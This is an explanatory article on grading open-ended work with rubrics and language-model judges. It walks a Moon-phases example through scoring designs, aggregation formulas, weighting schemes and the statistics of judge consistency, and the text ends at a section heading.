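# Rubric-based evaluation with a language model as judge

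## What a rubric-based judge reads and what it returns

Rubric-based evaluation with a language model as judge is a method of grading open-ended work such as essays, explanations, research reports and medical advice. Someone first writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria that good work should meet. A language model, called the judge, then reads the work alongside the rubric, decides whether the work meets each criterion, and explains each decision in a sentence or two. A fixed rule combines the decisions into a score. AI developers use such judges to compare systems and to supply the reward signal when they train new ones. *The Rules of the Game* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that rubrics and judges can exist without each other, since a model can give marks without a rubric and teachers used rubrics long before language models existed.

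### Why graders write criteria down

In schools and universities a rubric is a scoring guide for work that has no single right answer. ASCD's *What's Wrong and What's Right with Rubrics*, an article for teachers, lists its three parts as criteria, definitions of quality (level descriptions of what work at each score looks like) and a scoring strategy.

Teachers have good reason to want a rubric, because without one they can give the same work very different marks. *Analytic or Holistic* (Jönsson and Balan, 2018) describes a 1912 experiment by Starch and Elliott in which 142 English teachers marked the same two papers out of 100. One paper received marks from 60 to 97, and the other from 50 to 97. A repeat in 2011, with teachers specially trained to assess writing, produced marks from 50 to 93. Individual teachers are also inconsistent over time. In 1930 a researcher had 61 teachers mark the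 same history and geography answers twice, eleven weeks apart, and on most of the assignments only about a quarter of them gave the same assessment again. Some of these old tasks were poor by modern standards, and the graders did not always have the criteria that a rubric would have given them.

Explicit criteria help raters agree, but only up to a limit. *A review of rubric use in higher education* (Reddy and Andrade, 2010) found that rubrics tend to lead raters to interpret student work in fairly similar ways. But an earlier review that Jönsson and Balan cite found that most rubric-based assessments fell below the usual threshold for acceptable reliability. Explicit criteria are also meant to make grading more open. According to Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, universities moved towards them from the mid-1990s partly so that markers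 would reveal the grounds for a grade as they gave it.

### One overall score or one per criterion

A holistic grader gives the whole piece a single score, while an analytic grader scores each criterion separately and then combines the results. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) add a finer kind, the atomic rubric, in which every criterion is a minimal yes-or-no proposition. A single score doesn't show how it was made up. A 7 out of 10 could mean a correct answer that runs too long or a charming one with a mistake. A judge can read a detailed rubric and still return only one number, and Liu and colleagues note that this saves money but hides each criterion's contribution.

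It is less clear whether splitting the judgment also makes graders agree more. Jönsson and Balan randomly assigned 24 teachers to two ways of grading the English writing of four 12-year-olds. Teachers who graded each assignment as it arrived and then set a final grade agreed 66 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who received everything at once. The sample is small, and the "analytic" method split the material by assignment rather than by criterion. In *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026) had each assessor give every essay both a holistic and an analytic score, and found no significant difference between the two. The assessor's experience mattered more. However, the same person gave both scores, so one could easily have influenced the other.

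A language model can be made to judge each criterion separately, which is harder for a human marker, who can't choose to forget the rest of the essay. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) puts each criterion to the judge in a separate call, so the prompt for one criterion doesn't include the verdicts on earlier ones.

### From counting shared words to model judges

Before researchers used language models to grade generated text, their automatic methods mostly counted overlapping words. BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation, measure how many short word sequences a new text shares with a reference text. These metrics take little compute and always give the same score for the same texts, but they give low scores to good answers worded differently from the reference and high scores to wrong answers that use its vocabulary. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023)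 reports rank correlations between ROUGE and human ratings of summaries of roughly 0.06 to 0.30, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The correlations were higher where the human annotators had scored each summary by comparing it with the reference, which is close to what ROUGE does.

Chatbots made the problem more pressing, because most questions people ask them come with no reference text. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose between chatbot answers. Its choices matched human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. In *Prometheus* (2023), Kim, Shin and colleagues trained a smaller open model to grade answers against any rubric the user supplied, rather than a general idea of helpfulness.

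### What the judge reads

Take a small task: explain the Moon's phases to a 12-year-old in under 120 words. The rubric has five criteria, each with a weight.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Sunlight always lights half the Moon | +4 |
| We see a changing share of that half as the Moon orbits | +3 |
| Under 120 words | +1 |
| No unexplained technical terms | +1 |
| Blames the Earth's shadow | −4 |

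The judge also receives a reference answer:

The Sun always lights one half of the Moon. As the Moon travels around the Earth, about once a month, we see the bright half from different angles. When the whole bright half faces us, the Moon looks like a full circle. When the bright half faces away, we can hardly see the Moon at all. In between, we see part of the bright half, and that part grows and then shrinks.

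And this is the answer to be graded:

> The Sun always lights up one half of the Moon, and the other half stays dark. So why does the Moon seem to change shape? The Earth gets in the way of the sunlight and throws its shadow on the Moon. On some nights the shadow covers a big piece, and we see a thin slice. On other nights the shadow covers nothing, and we see a full, round Moon. After about a month, the whole thing starts again.

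The answer reads well and opens with almost the same words as the reference, but its explanation is wrong. The Moon's phases come from the angle at which we see its lit half, not from Earth's shadow, which causes lunar eclipses and falls on the Moon only rarely.

A judge can receive up to six kinds of input. Whatever its user leaves out, it has to fill in for itself.

| Input | In the Moon example | What the judge must guess without it |
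|---|---|---|
| Task | The request, with its reader and word limit | Who the explanation is for, and whether length matters |
| Work to be graded | The shadow answer | If part is missing or garbled, what that part contained |
| Rubric | The five weighted criteria | What counts, how much it counts, and where a pass begins |
| Reference answer | The 80-word explanation | What a correct answer contains |
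| Source documents | A textbook page on the Moon, say | Whether the factual claims are true, from training alone |
| Graded examples | Earlier explanations with their verdicts | How strict to be in borderline cases |

People often think they have supplied a rubric when they haven't. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt that asks for a rating from 1 to 10 for "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity" but doesn't describe those qualities. The judge has to decide what separates a 6 from a 7 and how far clear prose makes up for a factual error, and it may decide differently next time.

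A reference answer lets the judge compare two texts instead of solving the task itself. Kim and colleagues use one that would earn the top score. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 judgments. That fell to 6 when they told it to reason step by step, and to 3 when they gave it a reference solution. In one case, GPT-4 could solve the elementary problem when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was judging misled it. This was a tiny test of a 2023 model. A judge may also treat the reference as the only good answer, which does little harm in arithmetic but a good deal when grading essays.

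Graded examples show the judge what separates a pass from a failure. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 chose the same answer in 77.5 percent of cases with three examples in the prompt, up from 65 percent with none. They caution that a more consistent judge may not be more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch balance their examples between passes and failures, because a judge shown mostly passes may become biased toward passing work.

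### Kinds of criterion

All five Moon criteria are binary, meaning the work either meets them or does not. An ordinal criterion has ordered levels. Rao and Callison-Burch give the example of clarity of explanation, which can be unclear (0), somewhat clear (0.5) or very clear (1). A nominal criterion sorts work into unordered categories, such as the main type of error (factual, logical or none). More levels allow finer distinctions, but Brown University's *Why Use Rubrics?*, a guide for lecturers, warns that graders become less consistent as the number of levels goes up.

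Criteria also differ in where they come from. Chen and colleagues distinguish three origins, and the Moon rubric draws on all of them. The word limit comes from the task, and the half-lit Moon comes from outside knowledge, here astronomy. The shadow criterion comes from observed behaviour, since people keep making this mistake, and it has a negative weight because it describes a fault.

Rao and Callison-Burch take their advice on wording criteria from educational measurement. Each criterion should cover one thing, so "accurate and well-written" should become two criteria. Level descriptions should name something a reader can observe, such as "cites at least three peer-reviewed sources" rather than "demonstrates excellent research". The criteria should also measure the quality the grader cares about, and no software can check whether they do.

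### What the judge returns

The judge returns at least a score. A fuller output includes a verdict on each criterion, feedback explaining the verdict, and a quotation from the work as evidence. For the shadow answer, the fuller output could look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight always lights half the Moon | +4 | Met | States it outright: "The Sun always lights up one half of the Moon." |
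| We see a changing share of that half as the Moon orbits | +3 | Not met | Never mentions that the Moon moves around the Earth. Gives the shadow as the cause of the "thin slice". |
| Under 120 words | +1 | Met | 79 words. |
| No unexplained technical terms | +1 | Met | Everyday words throughout, such as "a full, round Moon". |
| Blames the Earth's shadow | −4 | Met | "The Earth gets in the way of the sunlight and throws its shadow on the Moon." This happens only in a lunar eclipse. |

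Simple addition gives 2 points out of a possible 9, though other rules for combining the verdicts exist.

The last row can be misread, because "met" on a negative criterion means that the fault is present and the answer loses points. Rao and Callison-Burch's prompt tells the judge to check whether the thing described in each criterion is present, and the scoring arithmetic then adds or subtracts the points. An answer that mentioned the shadow theory only to warn the child against it would not meet the criterion and would lose no points.

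The 4 points in the first row are debatable. If the Earth's shadow covered a big piece of the Moon every month, sunlight would not always light half of it, so the answer contradicts its opening sentence. A judge that takes each criterion in isolation still awards the points because the sentence is there. A teacher reading the whole answer might well conclude that the child had not understood that sentence.

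Some judges may also return "cannot assess". Rao and Callison-Burch reserve it for cases like garbled text or a missing attachment, such as a diagram that an explanation relies on. Work that fails a criterion should get "not met". Without the third option, a judge that can't assess the work has to guess "met" or "not met", and readers of the output can't tell that it guessed.

Feedback makes a score easier to question, but it does not prove how the judge reached it. Rao and Callison-Burch call such explanations "post-hoc rationalizations" and advise against letting them replace human review. Human graders can also justify a grade after deciding on it. In *Mark my words* (Bloxham, Boyd and Orr, 2011), twelve lecturers thought aloud while grading, and they judged the work as a whole. Many ignored the written criteria, and the rest mostly used them afterwards to check or justify the grade.

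### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

The Moon output is pointwise, meaning the judge scores one piece of work alone. In pairwise grading, the judge sees two answers to the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. Kim and colleagues consider pointwise grading harder, since the judge has nothing to compare the work with, but more practical, since it doesn't require a second answer. Zheng and colleagues add that pointwise grading can miss subtle differences, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise choices when the judge model changes. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten answers to 4,950 for a hundred.

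A pairwise choice also doesn't show how good either response is. A judge can pick a winner between two explanations that both wrongly attribute the Moon's phases to Earth's shadow.

### Interpretability, consistency, flexibility and validity

People want four things from such a judge. Interpretability is how well a reader can see from the output what the score is based on. Consistency is how reliably the judge gives the same work the same score when someone repeats the grading or makes trivial changes to the prompt's wording. Validity is how well the score measures the quality the grader meant to measure. Flexibility is how well the judge copes with new tasks, and with good answers that the rubric's author did not foresee.

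A score that changes from one run to the next cannot measure much, but a consistent score is not necessarily valid. A judge that gave every Moon explanation 5 out of 9 would be perfectly consistent and useless. Narrow criteria tend to make scores more consistent but less valid. For example, any two judges can agree on whether an essay cites three peer-reviewed papers, but the essay will pass even if the papers are irrelevant. Jönsson and Balan describe the same trade-off in school grading: marks from one kind of test are easy to combine reliably but cover only a fraction of what a pupil can do, while a varied portfolio shows more but is harder to grade consistently.

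Sadler objects to fixed criteria because experienced markers, he reports, meet work that is brilliant overall but not outstanding on each criterion, and mediocre work that does well on every criterion. Sometimes the marker can identify what made the difference as a criterion that nobody had listed. Suppose a Moon explanation tells the child to stand in a dark room with one lamp, hold a ball at arm's length and turn slowly on the spot. This may teach the phases better than the reference answer does, but the rubric has no line for a good demonstration, and the explanation loses 4 points if it never states that sunlight always lights half the Moon. A judge that follows the rubric strictly gives a score that anyone can trace, but undervalues the answer. If the judge adds credit for the demonstration, the score may be more accurate, but it no longer rests on the agreed criteria.

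Adding more criteria would help only to a limited extent. Sadler had collected more than 50 criteria for written work from published lists, compared with 6 to 12 in a typical rubric, and thought there could be more. He argues that holistic and analytic grading would give many works different grades, though he developed his observations in conversations with academics and does not quantify the difference. He suggests testing any rubric by trying to find or invent one piece of work that is plainly outstanding but does not excel on all the criteria, and another that is strong on all of them but not good. The lamp and ball may be an example of the first.

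He also exempts a class of tasks from the argument. If a design only has to be effective, efficient and robust, those criteria cover everything "quality" means, and a fixed list loses nothing. The Moon task is only partly like that. Its word limit is completely specified and a line of code could check it, but the rubric doesn't cover whether a 12-year-old would understand the Moon after reading the answer.

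## How the main designs turn criteria into a score

Adding up the five Moon verdicts gave 2 points out of 9, but many judges reach a score in other ways. Some pick a level on a described scale, others answer hundreds of yes-or-no questions, and some recent ones score against a rubric without writing any text. The design determines how much a reader can check afterwards. Changing the rule for combining verdicts can double a score even when the verdicts stay the same.

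### Picking a level on a described scale

Prometheus, the open judge that Kim and colleagues released in 2023, grades one quality at a time. It reads the task, the work, a reference answer and a rubric that describes each score from 1 to 5, then writes feedback before giving a score. For the Moon task, the rubric might measure whether a child would learn the right cause of the phases, with a 1 for a wrong cause and a 3 for a correct but incomplete one. The shadow answer would get a 1, with no credit for its true opening sentence, which was worth 4 points on the checklist.

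Almost all of the training data came from GPT-4. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics by hand, then gave them to GPT-4 four at a time to invent and paraphrase new ones until there were 1,000. GPT-4 wrote 20 tasks for each rubric and, for each task, one answer meant to deserve each score from 1 to 5, with matching feedback. This produced 100,000 answers, 20,000 at each score. The researchers kept answer lengths similar across scores so that the judge wouldn't learn to reward long answers.

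Each of these answers is labeled with the score GPT-4 was aiming for when it wrote it, and nobody graded them independently. An answer GPT-4 wrote to earn a 2 may not look much like a weaker model's best attempt. On test answers made in the same way, the judge's scores had a linear correlation of about 0.86 with the intended ones. On three sets of real chatbot answers, its correlation with GPT-4's scores was only about 0.47, while GPT-4's correlation with its own repeated scores was between 0.83 and 0.95. Kim and colleagues suspect that their long, detailed tasks were too unlike the short questions in those sets.

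On 45 answers, each with its own rubric, Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with human scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The sample is too small to tell whether Prometheus or GPT-4 agrees better with people, and the researchers left out coding and maths questions. Crowd workers who compared the written feedback preferred Prometheus's to GPT-4's 58.62 percent of the time. They rejected Prometheus's feedback mainly for being too critical and GPT-4's mainly for being vague.

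The researchers then trained a smaller version several times, leaving out one ingredient each time. These are its correlations with GPT-4's scores:

| Training set-up | Unfamiliar rubrics, answers written by GPT-4 | Real chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Everything included | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| No rubric | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| No written feedback | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| No reference answer | 0.626 | 0.349 |

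The reference answer mattered most. Removing the feedback also hurt, so writing an explanation before choosing a score seems to improve the score.

Prometheus also has to sample its text with some randomness, because its feedback became useless when Kim and colleagues turned the randomness off. The same answer can therefore get a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next.

### Averaging over possible scores

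A five-point scale produces many ties. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, noticed that on some tasks the judge gave nearly everything the same score, such as a 3, and that it usually returned whole numbers even when they asked for decimals. Their solution uses the way language models work. Before it prints a score, the model assigns a probability to every score it might print, and G-Eval takes the average weighted by those probabilities:

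score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

Suppose the judge gives one Moon explanation a 30 percent chance of a 1, 60 percent of a 2 and 10 percent of a 3. The explanation's score is the weighted average, 1.8. For another explanation, the probabilities of scores 1 through 5 are 5, 50, 35, 8 and 2 percent, which gives 2.52. A judge that printed only its most likely score would give both explanations a 2.

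GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so G-Eval estimated them by sampling 20 scores for each judgment and counting how often each score came up. This takes 20 times as much output as sampling one score, and it limits the estimates to steps of 0.05.

A G-Eval user supplies only the task and a definition of the quality being scored, such as coherence. The model expands the definition into evaluation steps, which then go into the prompt for every piece of work. These steps are worth checking before use because they can contain errors. One step in the paper's diagram contradicts itself by setting a scale of 1 to 10 and then describing it as "where 1 is the lowest and 5 is the highest".

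On a standard set of news summaries, G-Eval with GPT-4 had an average rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, compared with 0.474 for the best earlier method. Most of that correlation came from GPT-4 itself, since it fell only to 0.500 without the steps and to 0.502 without the probabilities. The probabilities helped GPT-3.5 more, raising its correlation from 0.346 to 0.401.

The judge is prompted to give only scores, so a reader gets 2.52 without a reason. The steps describe how the judge was supposed to work, but not what it found in this summary. That makes a bias harder to spot. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave higher average scores to summaries by GPT-3.5 than to human ones, even when people had preferred the human summary. However, the people comparing those summaries barely agreed with each other, so their preferences are an unreliable standard.

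### One call for each criterion

Autorubric, the software by Rao and Callison-Burch, makes one of these calls per judge for each criterion, so three judges would need 15 calls for the Moon rubric's five criteria. Each prompt includes an instruction to ignore the answer's overall quality, so that one strong impression, such as charming prose, doesn't affect every verdict. A reader who disputes the result can point to the verdict that seems wrong.

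When several judges vote on a binary criterion, the user can require a majority, a weighted majority, unanimity or just one vote in favour. *AsymmetryZero* (2026) describes a similar system in which a criterion passes only with a strict majority, so ties fail. This rule is strict when the criterion describes a desirable quality, but it would be lenient for a fault such as the Earth's shadow, because a tie would leave the fault unrecorded. The system can also settle some criteria without a judge, by comparing the final answer with a stored text.

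Separate calls can be cheap. Rao and Callison-Burch graded a chemistry test set of 819 verdicts for $0.51, or $0.92 with five graded examples in each prompt. But with separate calls, the judge can't see how criteria relate to one another. One chemistry question had a criterion for fully explaining a relationship, worth about 2 points, and another for partially explaining it, worth about 1. In one run, the judge matched the human grader on the partial criterion for only 5 of 32 students, mostly because it gave credit where the human had not. The two criteria look like alternatives, and a judge given only the second can't take into account that a student has already earned full marks. Rao and Callison-Burch instead attribute the mismatches to the general difficulty of partial credit.

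The alternative is to send all the criteria at once. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) does this with rubrics of 16 to 77 criteria, and the judge returns a score and a short reason for each. This takes one call instead of up to 77, and the judge can detect when two criteria overlap. But its verdict on one criterion can also influence the next, which Autorubric's separate calls are meant to prevent.

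### A tree of criteria

A flat list becomes hard to manage when the work is very large. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, which means grading whole collections of code and results. Each of its rubrics is a tree. The top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions, and the branches divide this into smaller requirements until an expert could check each final one, or leaf, in under 15 minutes. The judge decides whether the work meets each leaf, and software then works upwards, giving every parent the weighted average of its children's scores.

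The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total, from 69 in the smallest to 1,963 in the largest. A requirement's weight is relative only to the others under the same parent, so a long list of minor points in one branch doesn't reduce the share of a more important branch. If the Moon rubric had one branch for science and one for presentation, adding ten presentation criteria would split the presentation marks more ways without changing science's share of the score. In a flat list, the same ten criteria would reduce science's share.

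A tree also gives subtotals, which can change how a reader understands the overall score. The best agent in the main experiment, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 percent overall. It scored 35.4 percent on the leaves about writing correct code, 1.8 percent on those about running it successfully, and 0.7 percent on those about matching the paper's results. The agent earned most of its marks with code that looked right, and it replicated almost nothing. Starace and colleagues deliberately included the leaves about code so that the score would reflect partial progress.

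Later requirements generally rely on earlier ones, but the tree doesn't record which leaves depend on which others. The judge does see some of the preceding requirements as context, with an instruction not to grade them.

Each of these detailed rubrics took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's original authors, and can't be used for any other paper. Grading one attempt with OpenAI's o3-mini cost about $66, because the judge has to read the paper and the relevant files again for every leaf. An expert would need tens of hours to grade an attempt. The researchers tried cutting the tree off at the third level and having the judge give each remaining branch a score between 0 and 1. On the one attempt they report, this cut the cost to a tenth and the score stayed close to the original, but they had also seen cases where it worked badly.

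### Scoring levels without writing

Some judges skip the writing altogether. RubriX, which Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026), in *RubriX*, released in October 2026, turns texts into long lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It makes one list from the work, its context and the criterion together, and another from each level description. Then it measures how closely the work matches each level, using a similarity whose maximum is 1. It multiplies the similarities by 100 and converts them into probabilities:

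probability of level k = exp(100 × similarity to level k) ÷ the sum of the same quantity over all levels

Similarities of 0.62, 0.64 and 0.61 to three levels would become probabilities of about 11, 84 and 4 percent. Small differences in similarity therefore change the probabilities a lot, and training has to get those differences right. Training used 34,261 graded examples and penalised a guess two levels off more than one that was one level off.

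Because the level descriptions don't change from one answer to the next, RubriX can store their numbers and reuse them. A judgment takes about 28 milliseconds whether the descriptions are 10 tokens long or 3,000 (a token is a word or part of one). With five levels, an ordinary language model of the same size slowed from 32 to 516 milliseconds as the descriptions got longer. RubriX is slower the first time it uses a rubric because it has to process the level descriptions.

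RubriX chose the correct level 75.4 percent of the time on rubrics it had not seen but that came from the same sources as its training data. Jev, a commercial judge that also scores options without generating text, was correct 57.1 percent of the time. But Jev was the most accurate on six of eight sets of human-labelled work. RubriX was usually within about 5 percentage points, though it trailed by 14.1 points on a checklist for legal answers. Paramasivam and Rajkumar conclude that RubriX suits users who can train it on rubrics like their own, and that a general judge such as Jev is better for unfamiliar rubrics.

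They also note that RubriX is worse at checking specific facts because it processes the answer and the level description separately. This matters for the Moon task, where an explanation that gives the Earth's shadow as the cause and one that warns against that mistake use many of the same words. RubriX might well tell them apart, but if it scored one wrongly, there would be no written reason to inspect.

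The designs differ less in how many times they run a model than in what each run produces. Here is how they would handle five criteria like those in the Moon rubric:

| Design | Model runs for one answer | What a reader can check | When someone repeats the grading | Use on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described scale (Prometheus) | 5 | Feedback and the chosen level description | The score may move by a whole level | Any quality someone can describe in levels |
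| Averaged score (G-Eval) | 5, or 100 sampled scores if the model hides its probabilities | The evaluation steps, but no reasons | Averaging smooths out small changes | Needs only a definition of each quality |
| Checklist (Autorubric) | 5 per judge | A verdict and a reason for each criterion | A changed verdict moves the score by that criterion's weight | Someone must write criteria that fit the task |
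| Tree (PaperBench) | 5, though its real trees average 416 | Verdicts, reasons and subtotals | One changed leaf hardly matters in a big tree | Weeks of work for each paper |
| Level matching (RubriX) | 5, without any writing | A probability for each level | Little should change, as nothing is sampled | Weaker on unfamiliar kinds of rubric |

### Two formulas, two scores

A checklist still needs a rule that turns its verdicts into one number. Autorubric adds the weights of the criteria that the answer meets, including the negative ones, and divides by the total of the positive weights. The shadow answer earned 4 + 1 + 1 points and lost 4:

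(6 − 4) ÷ 9 = 0.22

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, who train models against rubric scores, use another rule. An answer earns points for each good quality it has and for each fault it avoids. They divide by the total of all the weights, ignoring minus signs. The shadow answer has 6 points' worth of good qualities and didn't avoid the one fault:

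(6 + 0) ÷ (9 + 4) = 0.46

The verdicts are the same, and the second score is more than twice the first. Other answers to the Moon task would fare like this:

| Answer | Net points | Autorubric | Mahmoud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference answer | 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Meets every good criterion but also blames the shadow | 5 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| The shadow answer | 2 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| "The Moon is very pretty." | 2 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
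| Short and plain, with only the shadow theory | −2 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Long and full of jargon, with only the shadow theory | −4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For this rubric, the second formula is the net points plus 4, divided by 13, so it ranks answers in the same order as the first, except at the very bottom. The choice matters more when someone sets a pass mark, as *AsymmetryZero* does. With a pass mark of 0.4, the shadow answer passes under only one of the formulas. The choice can also matter when someone averages over many tasks, because the second formula gives answers points for avoiding penalties, which add up on any rubric with a lot of them. On the Moon rubric, an answer that met none of the good criteria but didn't mention shadows would still get 4/13, or 0.31.

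Rewording a criterion can also switch between the two results. If the rubric's author replaces "Blames the Earth's shadow", worth −4, with "Does not blame the Earth's shadow", worth +4, Autorubric's own formula gives the shadow answer 6/13. The formulas agree whenever all the weights are positive, as they were in the data that Mahmoud and colleagues used, so the part of their formula that handles faults never applied.

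### Clipping and missing verdicts

Autorubric's formula can give a negative score, which the software raises to 0. Without this clipping, the last two answers in the table would get −0.22 and −0.44. Both get 0 instead, so a reader who sees only the scores can't tell that one answer is worse. If a rubric lists only faults, there are no positive weights to divide by, so Autorubric starts at 1 and subtracts the share of the penalties that the answer incurs.

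When the judge returns "cannot assess" for a criterion, Autorubric by default removes that criterion from the calculation, including from the total it divides by. Suppose the shadow answer had referred to a missing diagram, and the judge couldn't tell whether the answer covered the Moon's changing appearance. The total would drop by that criterion's 3 points, and the score would rise from 2/9 to 2/6, or 0.33. If the judge abstained on the shadow criterion instead, the penalty would not apply and the score would be 6/9, or 0.67.

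Skipping a criterion is fair when the judge's software failed to load a file, but a bad idea when the writer can benefit by leaving something out. Users of Autorubric can choose to give no points, partial credit, or a fail. Half credit for the changing appearance would make the score 3.5/9, or 0.39, which is even higher than the score from skipping it. Readers can't tell from a single score which of these rules produced it, so evaluators should also report the number of abstentions.

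### When minor points outweigh a fatal fault

A weighted sum lets points on one criterion make up for losses on another, so "The Moon is very pretty", which explains nothing, gets the same 0.22 as the shadow answer, which teaches a child something false. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example. With equal weights, an answer that names the wrong city as the capital of France but has a heading and a friendly closing line beats one that correctly says Paris. Overlapping criteria cause similar trouble. In a second example, an answer gets credit three times for a single recommendation and beats a more informative one.

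Better weights help with this, but they are hard to choose. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, gives its rubric writers a scale from −3 to +3 with a definition for each value. A −3 is for errors that make the response actively harmful or completely invalidate its reasoning. A +1 is for a "nice-to-have" detail, so in a plain sum, three of these details cancel out one −3 error.

Yang and colleagues have a model compare the criteria two at a time and pick the more important one. The model compares each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if it is the same both times. The more important criterion should get a fixed multiple of the other's weight. With a multiple of 2, a criterion that beats two equally important ones would get half the total weight, and the others a quarter each. Real comparisons often contradict one another, so the method finds the weights that fit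 them best overall (the principal eigenvector of the table of comparisons). If the contradictions are too serious, the model repeats all the comparisons. Five criteria take 20 comparisons per round, but the weights are set only once per task, however many answers there are to grade.

On six sets of paired answers, scoring with these weights picked the better answer more often than scoring with equal weights. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and compared four ways of combining them: a weighted list, a tree, and a further reweighting of each. None was consistently more accurate than the others, however, and one of the reweightings gained just 0.27 percentage points with one judge. The results may be compatible, because the simplest version in that experiment already gave each criterion an importance from 1 to 5. Sensible weights may be much better than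 equal ones even if refining them adds very little.

A moderate weight cannot rule out the problem completely. Under Autorubric's formula, the shadow theory would guarantee a score of 0 only if its penalty were at least 9, the sum of all the positive weights. A penalty that large works as a fixed rule, and it is clearer to write it as one. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, has two such rules. A failed "blocker" caps the score, for example at 0.60, however well the agent does elsewhere. A "gate" carries no weight but is a condition the work must pass, such as leaving the project's existing tests unchanged.

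These rules are easy to explain, but they make the score depend heavily on one verdict. If the judge's verdict on whether the shadow answer blames the shadow changes, Autorubric's score moves between 0.22 and 0.67. With a gate that sets failing work to 0, it would move between 0 and 0.67. Gates are therefore safest where a program can check them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* uses programs to check most of its criteria and gives language-model judges less than 1 percent of the total weight, because of concerns about their bias and reliability.

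### Hidden weights

A criterion's influence on the score may also differ from its weight in the rubric when the judge returns a degree of confidence instead of a plain yes or no. Suppose the judge gives 0.95 to answers that meet one criterion and 0.05 to those that don't, but gives 0.70 and 0.40 for another criterion. It separates good answers from bad on both, but meeting the first criterion raises the score three times as much as meeting the second, even if the rubric gives them equal weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes this effect in systems that train models on rubric scores. Converting the scores into probabilities that a criterion is met doesn't help much, because confident judgments end up close to 0 or 1, which is nearly the same as using binary verdicts.

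*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that equal weights ignore how sure the judge is. Judges find it easier to check a length limit than to assess tone, so the paper proposes taking confidence into account. It is reasonable to trust an uncertain verdict less, but a judge can be more confident about less important criteria. In the Moon rubric, the word limit is the easiest criterion to check and is worth 1 point, while the judge might reasonably hesitate over whether a muddled explanation attributes the phases to the Earth's shadow. If confidence alone set the weights, the word limit could count for more than the cause of the phases.

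## What statistics of agreement and repeatability can show

Every rule for combining verdicts assumes that the verdicts are sound. To test this, evaluators have the judge grade the same work again, or have experts grade it too. Repeated grading shows only how consistent the judge is. Comparison with experts gives some evidence of validity, but the usual agreement statistics can look good even when the judge passes far too much work.

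### Why a judge can be consistent and wrong

Measurement theory treats a score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + random error

Random error changes with every grading and averages out to zero. Bias stays the same, so repetition can't reveal it. Suppose the shadow answer deserves 2 points out of 9, but its clear prose inflates the judge's score to 5 on average, with a variance of 1 between gradings. If the random errors are independent, the sum of k gradings has k times the variance of one, and dividing that sum by k divides its variance by k²:

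variance of the average = k × variance ÷ k² = variance ÷ k

The average of 100 gradings will typically be within a tenth of a point of 5, which is still 3 points too high. With k gradings, the expected squared error of the average is the squared bias plus the remaining variance, or 9 + 1/k, so going from one grading to 100 reduces it from 10 to 9.01.

Majority voting can even make a wrong verdict more likely. If the judge wrongly returns "met" 60 percent of the time, a majority of three gradings will be wrong 65 percent of the time, and a majority of eleven 75 percent. Experiments do find gains from averaging, but averaging repeated gradings from one judge can only remove its random error. Combining different models reduces bias only where their biases differ.

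### Dividing a grading budget

Some answers need more repetition than others. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, divide a fixed number of gradings so as to keep the largest error on any answer small. Each answer gets a share of the budget in proportion to its variance:

gradings for one answer = total gradings × its variance ÷ the sum of all variances

If the scores for two Moon explanations have variances of 1 and 9, splitting 20 gradings equally between them gives average scores with variances of 0.1 and 0.9. Grading the first explanation 2 times and the second 18 times gives both averages a variance of 0.5.

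Nobody knows the variances in advance, so the method starts by grading every answer the same number of times. After that, it always grades the answer whose average looks least certain. It judges this using a cautious upper estimate of the variance, so that a few similar early scores don't end the grading too soon.

Saha and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 chatbot answers and 30 stored gradings of each. When GPT-4.1 nano graded helpfulness, their method's largest error after 50,000 gradings was 0.265, compared with 0.413 for an equal split, which still had an error of 0.291 after 100,000. They conclude that their method needs about half as many gradings as an equal split, though this held in only four of their eight combinations of model and graded quality.

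The method also graded every answer about 20 times before it began to adapt, so this version would have no benefit at five gradings per answer. "Error" here means distance from the judge's own average score. The method assumes that the judge's errors average out to zero, so it doesn't remove any bias.

### Repeating the grading with trivial changes

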